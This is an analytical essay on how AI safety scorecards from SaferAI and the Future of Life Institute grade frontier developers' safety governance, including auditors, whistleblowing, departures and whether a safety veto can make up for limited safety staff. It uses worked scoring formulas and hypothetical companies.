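The Illinois law requires auditors to follow accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence. But a compliance audit can't find a violation if the company's written policy says only that it "may" act. Outsiders also need to see the findings. SaferAI scored all twelve companies 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report on their models without interference, which isn't an encouraging precedent for auditors whom the companies choose and pay.

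The European Union can get closer to a record of how safety teams have used their authority. Its officials can request decision records from companies that have signed its code. Companies must include their reasons in these records and keep the records for at least ten years. The records could show that a safety adviser objected to a release and who overruled the objection, though the public wouldn't necessarily find out.

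The White House deadline will at first produce only the weakest evidence, the names of an internal team and an auditor at each company. The auditors' first findings would be better evidence if they covered releases as well as written controls and the companies published them.

### Titles and committees created for marks

Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Scorecards are useful because companies respond to them, but a company can respond by changing either how it makes decisions or how it describes them.

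A developer can raise its score with little effort by changing how it describes its governance. Under SaferAI's weights, a board committee with a well-written charter could add eight or nine points to a governance score. This would nearly double Google DeepMind's score of 11%, even if the directors met twice a year and read nothing beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing general safety pledges, which one reviewer called "generic".

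A safety role created for show can gain real authority. The new head of safety may take the job seriously, colleagues may start bringing them problems, and abolishing the post would attract more attention than never creating it. The risk committees that US law required banks to set up are a less encouraging precedent.

Raters can make this kind of gaming harder by asking for evidence that takes time to build. For example, they could ask how often a committee met, how many releases it considered, and how many it delayed or changed. They could also withhold most of the marks until a new body has operated for a year. A company could still lie, but inventing a year of meetings would involve many more people than writing a charter, and any of them might later reveal the lie.

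Another check is to ask the chief executive and the head of safety separately what happens when they disagree about a release. If both describe the same procedure, they at least know it, though the company may not follow it in practice. If their answers differ, the company hasn't settled who has the authority, regardless of what is written in its framework.

### Departures and whistleblowers

Employees can see whether a veto works, and former employees have less reason to protect a company's grades. Jan Leike's public complaint about computing power and Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India revealed things that no framework would have shown. Departures can also affect a rater's advice. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety capacity it had lost.

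A single resignation is weak evidence that a safety team lacks authority, because people also leave for money, out of exhaustion or to start their own companies, and those who leave angry are more likely to speak publicly. Several departures from the same team soon after a disputed launch are stronger evidence, and they give a rater good reason to ask who made the decision. A long vacancy can be even more informative. If a company kept releasing models while nobody held the post whose approval its framework required, the company evidently didn't need that approval in practice.

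Whistleblower laws help with only some disputes. California and Illinois protect employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's AI law. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An executive who overrules the head of safety hasn't necessarily created such a danger or broken the law. If the company's written framework prohibited the override, an employee would have a much clearer violation to report.

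Employees may not feel free to speak. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and its reviewers found that several companies' conduct didn't match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture, partly because the company promises not to use such agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns.

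DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation, and the institute's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of incidents. Staff at these companies may have nothing to complain about, or may be afraid to complain. Or perhaps nobody there has enough authority over safety for an executive to overrule.

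## Do scorecards let authority make up for missing staff and money?

Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute marks safety staff or budget separately, so a company can lack both and lose few marks. Both raters average their marks, so a good board committee can make up for marks lost to limited testing. Averaging gives the committee the same credit whether the company has two hundred testers or none. The totals therefore treat authority and resources as neither substitutes nor complements, although the institute's reviewers may treat them as one or the other when they grade a domain.

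### Offsetting and interaction

A score allows offsetting if extra authority can make up for missing staff in the total. It has an interaction if the credit for extra staff depends on how much authority the safety team already has. For example, if a university admits students on their total marks in English and mathematics, a high mark in English can offset a low one in mathematics. There is no interaction, because ten more marks in mathematics add ten to the total whatever the applicant's English mark.

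Suppose a rater scores a company from 0 to 1 on authority (*A*) and on resources (*R*), then combines the scores into a total *S*, with weight *w* on authority.

| Rule | Formula | Loss of resources that a small gain in authority offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *S* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*R* | *w*/(1 − *w*) times the gain, at every company |
| Geometric mean | *S* = *A*^*w* × *R*^(1−*w*) | *w*/(1 − *w*) × *R*/*A* times the gain |
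| Minimum | *S* = the lower of *A* and *R* | None, if authority is already the higher mark |

The next table applies these rules, with equal weights, to Alder (five safety staff and a binding veto), Birch (two hundred safety staff and no veto), and Cedar, another hypothetical developer, with average staffing and authority.

| Company | Authority | Resources | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
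|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cedar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Birch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum gives all three companies the same score. Alder would have to raise its resources score from 0.1 to about 0.28 to match Cedar under the geometric mean, and to 0.5 under the minimum.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) uses two imaginary countries to show how averaging lets a high score make up for low ones. Each is scored on four measures, such as income per person and unemployment. One country gets 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gets 6 on everything. Both average 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only about 2.1, while the second's is still 6. The handbook adds that a geometric mean gives a country more reason to improve in its weakest area.

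Testing for interaction requires a different measure, the cross-derivative ∂²*S*/∂*A*∂*R*, which is how much the value of a little more *R* changes as *A* rises. If it is positive, *A* and *R* are complements. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts apply the idea of complements to factories in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), where a company that can switch its machines quickly gains more from offering many products. Under the weighted sum, each extra unit of *R* adds 1 − *w* whatever *A* is, so the cross-derivative is zero. Under the geometric mean, it is *w*(1 − *w*)*A*^(*w*−1)*R*^(−*w*), which is always positive.

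The minimum has a corner where the two marks are equal, so comparing whole steps is easier. The table shows how much a company's total increases when its resources mark rises from 0.1 to 0.2. It includes a fourth rule, taking the higher of the two marks, because a rater would score perfect substitutes that way.

| Rule | Gain if authority is 0.1 | Gain if authority is 0.9 | Implied relationship |
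|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 0.04 | 0.12 | Complements |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | Complements |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0 | Substitutes |

The logarithm of the geometric mean is a weighted sum of logarithms, and it ranks companies in the same order as the geometric mean itself. A ranking can therefore show how much offsetting a rater allows, but not whether the rater thinks authority and staff make each other more effective. To show that, the size of the score has to measure something, such as the percentage fall in the chance of a serious accident. When Stelling and colleagues discuss the benefits of better frameworks, they assume only that higher quality goes along with lower risk, not that a score measures how much lower.

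### What SaferAI's weights allow

Stelling and colleagues calculate almost all their scores as weighted averages, so a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, and the weights determine by how much. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table, a board committee has three times the weight of an executive risk officer, so one point gained for the committee offsets three points lost for the officer. Anthropic got 75% for its officer and 25% for its board's limited role, and each added 0.6 points to its total.

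Authority can also offset weak commitments to testing. SaferAI gives 1.25% of the total for saying how often the company will test its models. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% on this criterion and OpenAI 0%, which put OpenAI 1.25 points behind. But OpenAI got 90% for its board committee, 65 points more than Anthropic, and this was worth 1.6 points. In SaferAI's total, the committee more than made up for the missing test schedule. (OpenAI may still test often, since the mark covers only what it promises.)

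The effect is large enough to determine which company ranks first. The table shows five companies' totals, recalculated from the scores that Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI's four dimensions.

| Company | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 32% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 19% | 11% |
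| xAI | 16% | 14% | 5% |

Anthropic leads under the weighted sum because its 49% for governance makes up for its 21% in risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI has no dimension below 28% and moves ahead under either of the other rules. In the first two columns, the companies are within about a point of each other, which is less than the marks can reliably distinguish, so calling them tied would be fairer.

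### Resources in SaferAI's 65 criteria

None of the 65 criteria grades how many safety staff a company has, how much it spends on safety, or what share of its computing power goes to safety work. Four criteria include resources, but only as one item among several.

| Criterion | What it asks about resources | Share of total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 Internal search for unknown risks | Time, access and resources for the company's own testers | 3.5% | 10% |
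| 1.2.2 External search for unknown risks | The same for outside testers | 1.5% | 10% |
| 3.2.1.1 Drawing out a model's abilities | Details such as the computing power used for extra training | 1.5% | 90% |
| 4.2.1 Executive risk officer | Enough staff for the officer's duties | 0.8% | 75% |

A fifth gives credit for having a central risk team, regardless of its size. If two companies published the same framework, SaferAI would give them the same total even if one had two testers and the other two hundred. Authority doesn't have to make up for a shortage of testers, because SaferAI doesn't deduct marks for one.

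The risk officer criterion is the only one that directly combines authority with resources. Because the officer "must" have the relevant staff, staffing seems to be a minimum requirement that authority can't replace. But SaferAI gives partial credit, and a rater could just as well average the two parts. Anthropic's score of 75% doesn't show which reading is right. To support that score, Stelling and colleagues quote the officer's duty to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", which is a responsibility for the policy's resources and not evidence that the officer has any staff.

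Meta's latest framework would be a better test. In it, Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power, but puts the director under the executive who approves releases. If SaferAI gave that role a high mark, the promised resources would seem to have made up for its lack of independence.

SaferAI uses other rules elsewhere. For security measures, it uses the maximum rule, which counts the higher of a company's marks for its own evidence and its commitment to outside verification, and so treats the two as substitutes. For risk coverage, it uses a conditional rule, under which a company can leave out a major risk and still score well if it has justified the omission. The raters could have made credit for a risk committee depend on the company having people to inform it, but they would first have needed a mark for whether it has those people.

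### Staffing in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected a little more evidence on staff, but only Z.ai answered the institute's survey with a number ("10+"). Google DeepMind's answer to the staffing question is blank in the published version.

The institute put the team descriptions in the Risk Governance sheet under "Culture", next to the rules on whistleblowing and retaliation, because the sheet follows SaferAI's headings, which don't include one for staff. Reviewers could see OpenAI's list of eight safety teams and projects a few pages after reading that its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Their instructions didn't cover how to weigh one against the other.

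The reference texts in the sheet repeatedly pair authority with resources, which hints that one may not replace the other. In the Seoul summit commitments, companies agree to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". A voluntary Chinese standard includes checks on whether senior leaders define responsibilities and provide enough resources, and the European code has a similar pair of duties. But these texts are only background for the reviewers, and they mention both without giving a rule for combining them.

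The reviewers gave some credit for staff. The institute says Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades in the Safety Frameworks domain because they have dedicated safety teams. Neither has published a framework, and both got a D-. DeepSeek, which had signed the same Chinese industry pledge, got an F. A D- is worth 0.7 points on the usual American scale, so if the teams explain the whole difference, they added about 0.1 to each company's overall score. The teams may explain less of the difference, since reviewers also found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

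Z.ai and Alibaba got some credit for their safety teams, although neither has documented who can stop a release. That is hard to reconcile with a strict minimum, under which staff would be worthless without authority. Reviewers also complained that OpenAI's leaders can override its advisory group, which is evidence against the opposite view, that a large safety staff fully replaces authority. At least some of the panel seem to hold a view between these two, though the comments may come from different people.

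We can't be more precise because reviewers choose their own weights and the institute publishes only the average. If one reviewer used the weighted sum and another used the minimum, they would give Alder 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. Two reviewers who both used the geometric mean would also average 0.3. The averages for Cedar and Birch would match too, so a reader couldn't tell whether the two reviewers agreed or completely disagreed.

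Rating more companies wouldn't necessarily help. To detect an interaction between authority and staffing, a reader would need companies with every combination of high or low authority and many or few staff. The reader would also need to know which combination each company had, and only one of the nine has given even a rough staff number.

It is easier to see how the domain grades combine. All six count equally, so a company can lose a grade point in Risk Assessment, which covers testing, and regain it in Safety Frameworks. Because testing takes people and money, this is the closest the index comes to a trade between authority and resources. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, Risk Governance would count one and a half times as much as Human Uplift Trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause serious harm. A company that ran no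 such trials could make up the loss by improving its governance.

### Is a veto worth more than a large team?

Someone who prefers Alder's five staff with a veto to Birch's two hundred without one is claiming that authority should count for more than staff. In a weighted sum, Alder scores higher than Birch whenever authority has more than half the weight. With 70% of the weight on authority, for instance, Alder gets 0.66 and Birch 0.34. The preference for Alder could be right whether or not authority and staff make each other more useful.

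A rough calculation shows when Alder is safer. The chance of stopping a dangerous release is the chance that staff find the flaw multiplied by the chance that their finding stops the release. Suppose the flaw is well hidden, so that Alder's team would find it 30% of the time and Birch's team 90%. If Alder's head of safety always uses the veto when the team finds a flaw, Alder has a 30% chance of stopping the release. Birch does better if its chief executive acts on more than a third of the warnings. If both teams are certain to find the flaw, Birch matches Alder only if its chief executive acts on every warning.

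This assumes that a launch goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. Alder might instead require the product side to show that a model is safe before it goes out. The head of safety could then refuse a model simply because nobody had tested it properly, and would stop many dangerous models without finding their flaws.

This rule also stops harmless models. If one model in twenty is dangerous, an officer who refuses every untested model will hold back nineteen harmless ones for each dangerous one. Few companies would put up with that for long. More testers would still help Alder, but mainly by clearing the harmless models sooner, so the product managers might be the ones asking for more testers.

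I expect the default to matter more than the size of the team, at least while the tests are weak. SaferAI grades something close to this by giving a company credit for promising to pause development or deployment if it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. Under the weights that Stelling and colleagues published, that criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, more than a board committee. A scorecard built on the case for Alder would give most of its weight to that criterion and one for a binding veto together. Its graders would still have to check that the company keeps to the rule when a launch is late.

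### Is a veto blind without testers?

The multiplication in that calculation makes authority and staff complements, since a veto based on test findings has no effect if the testers find nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed, so even an officer with a binding veto would have had to judge those models without that evidence.

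But testers also fix problems before anyone has to decide on a release, which makes a veto less necessary. Let *f* be the share of dangerous flaws that staff fix early, and *d* the chance that they find each remaining flaw before launch. If the chief executive would otherwise ignore every warning, a binding veto stops an extra (1 − *f*) × *d* of the flaws. The figures below are invented.

| Safety staff | Flaws fixed early (*f*) | Chance of finding a remaining flaw (*d*) | Extra flaws that a veto stops |
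|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25 | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| 225 | 70% | 90% | 27% |

The first twenty extra staff double the value of the veto, and the next two hundred cut it by more than half. In general, hiring makes a veto more valuable as long as *d* grows by a larger percentage than 1 − *f* shrinks. Authority and staff can therefore be complements at a small company and substitutes at a large one. Outsiders can't tell which applies to a given developer, because they would need to know its staff numbers and roughly how many problems the staff fix early.

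Using a veto well also depends more on information than on the number of staff, and a company can get some of that information from outside. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testers included American and British government bodies and METR. A small safety team with good outside testers may know more than a larger one without them, but the results have to arrive before the decision is made. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, so they could inform the decision on public release but not the one on internal use.

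A rater who accepted this view could give a company two marks for each major risk, one for how likely it is to discover the risk and one for whether anyone could then stop the release. The lower mark would count. A company with a good board committee and a strong veto but no serious biological testing would get a low mark for biological risk.

The minimum has drawbacks. One misread sentence in a framework can determine the whole result, and SaferAI's marks have moved by 25 points without a change in the text. A company also gets no credit for improving its stronger side. The geometric mean is less strict, but a single zero still makes the total zero. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues got 0% on three criteria, one of which is a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A geometric mean of all 65 criteria would therefore give every company zero.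 A rater could avoid this by combining only a few broad marks, such as one for testing capacity and one for authority.

### Do raters grade authority only because staffing is hidden?

A more sceptical view is that raters pay attention to authority because they can read about it, while companies keep staff numbers and budgets private. This is partly true of the index, since the Future of Life Institute designed its indicators around what companies disclose. But in the survey section on safety practices, frameworks and teams, the institute also asks for staff numbers, and it does not ask who can stop a release.

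However, the reviewers who advised OpenAI seem to have cared about authority itself, not just as a substitute for missing staff data. They had a list of OpenAI's safety teams and still objected to the override. The change they asked for wouldn't add any researchers, so they would have had little reason to request it if they saw authority only as a sign of how well a company funds safety.

Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for why SaferAI leaves out staff and money, because SaferAI grades promises. A framework could promise 10% of research computing power to safety, or a minimum number of testers for each release, and raters could grade that promise without seeing internal accounts. Most companies might score zero, but SaferAI already has criteria on which all of them do. A better explanation is probably the focus on processes and roles that Stelling and colleagues borrowed from other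 industries.

Z.ai's case suggests that companies may gain little by disclosing staff numbers. Z.ai gave a staff figure, but the reported reason for its higher grade was that it had a dedicated team. Alibaba Cloud got the same credit without giving a figure.

A rater who believed that secrecy was the main problem could show the missing information as a range. With equal weights, Alder's mark of 0.9 for authority would put its total between 0.45 and 0.95, with the top of the range requiring a perfect mark for its undisclosed resources. The table compares this with scorecards built on the other two views.

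| Scorecard | Alder | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the weight on authority | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Lower of the two marks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights, resources undisclosed | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If the rater ranked companies by the bottom of the range, Birch would have the most to gain from publishing its staff numbers. Its score would rise from 0.05 to 0.50, while Alder's would rise only from 0.45 to 0.50. Companies with large safety teams would probably disclose first, and readers could then wonder about the ones that hadn't.
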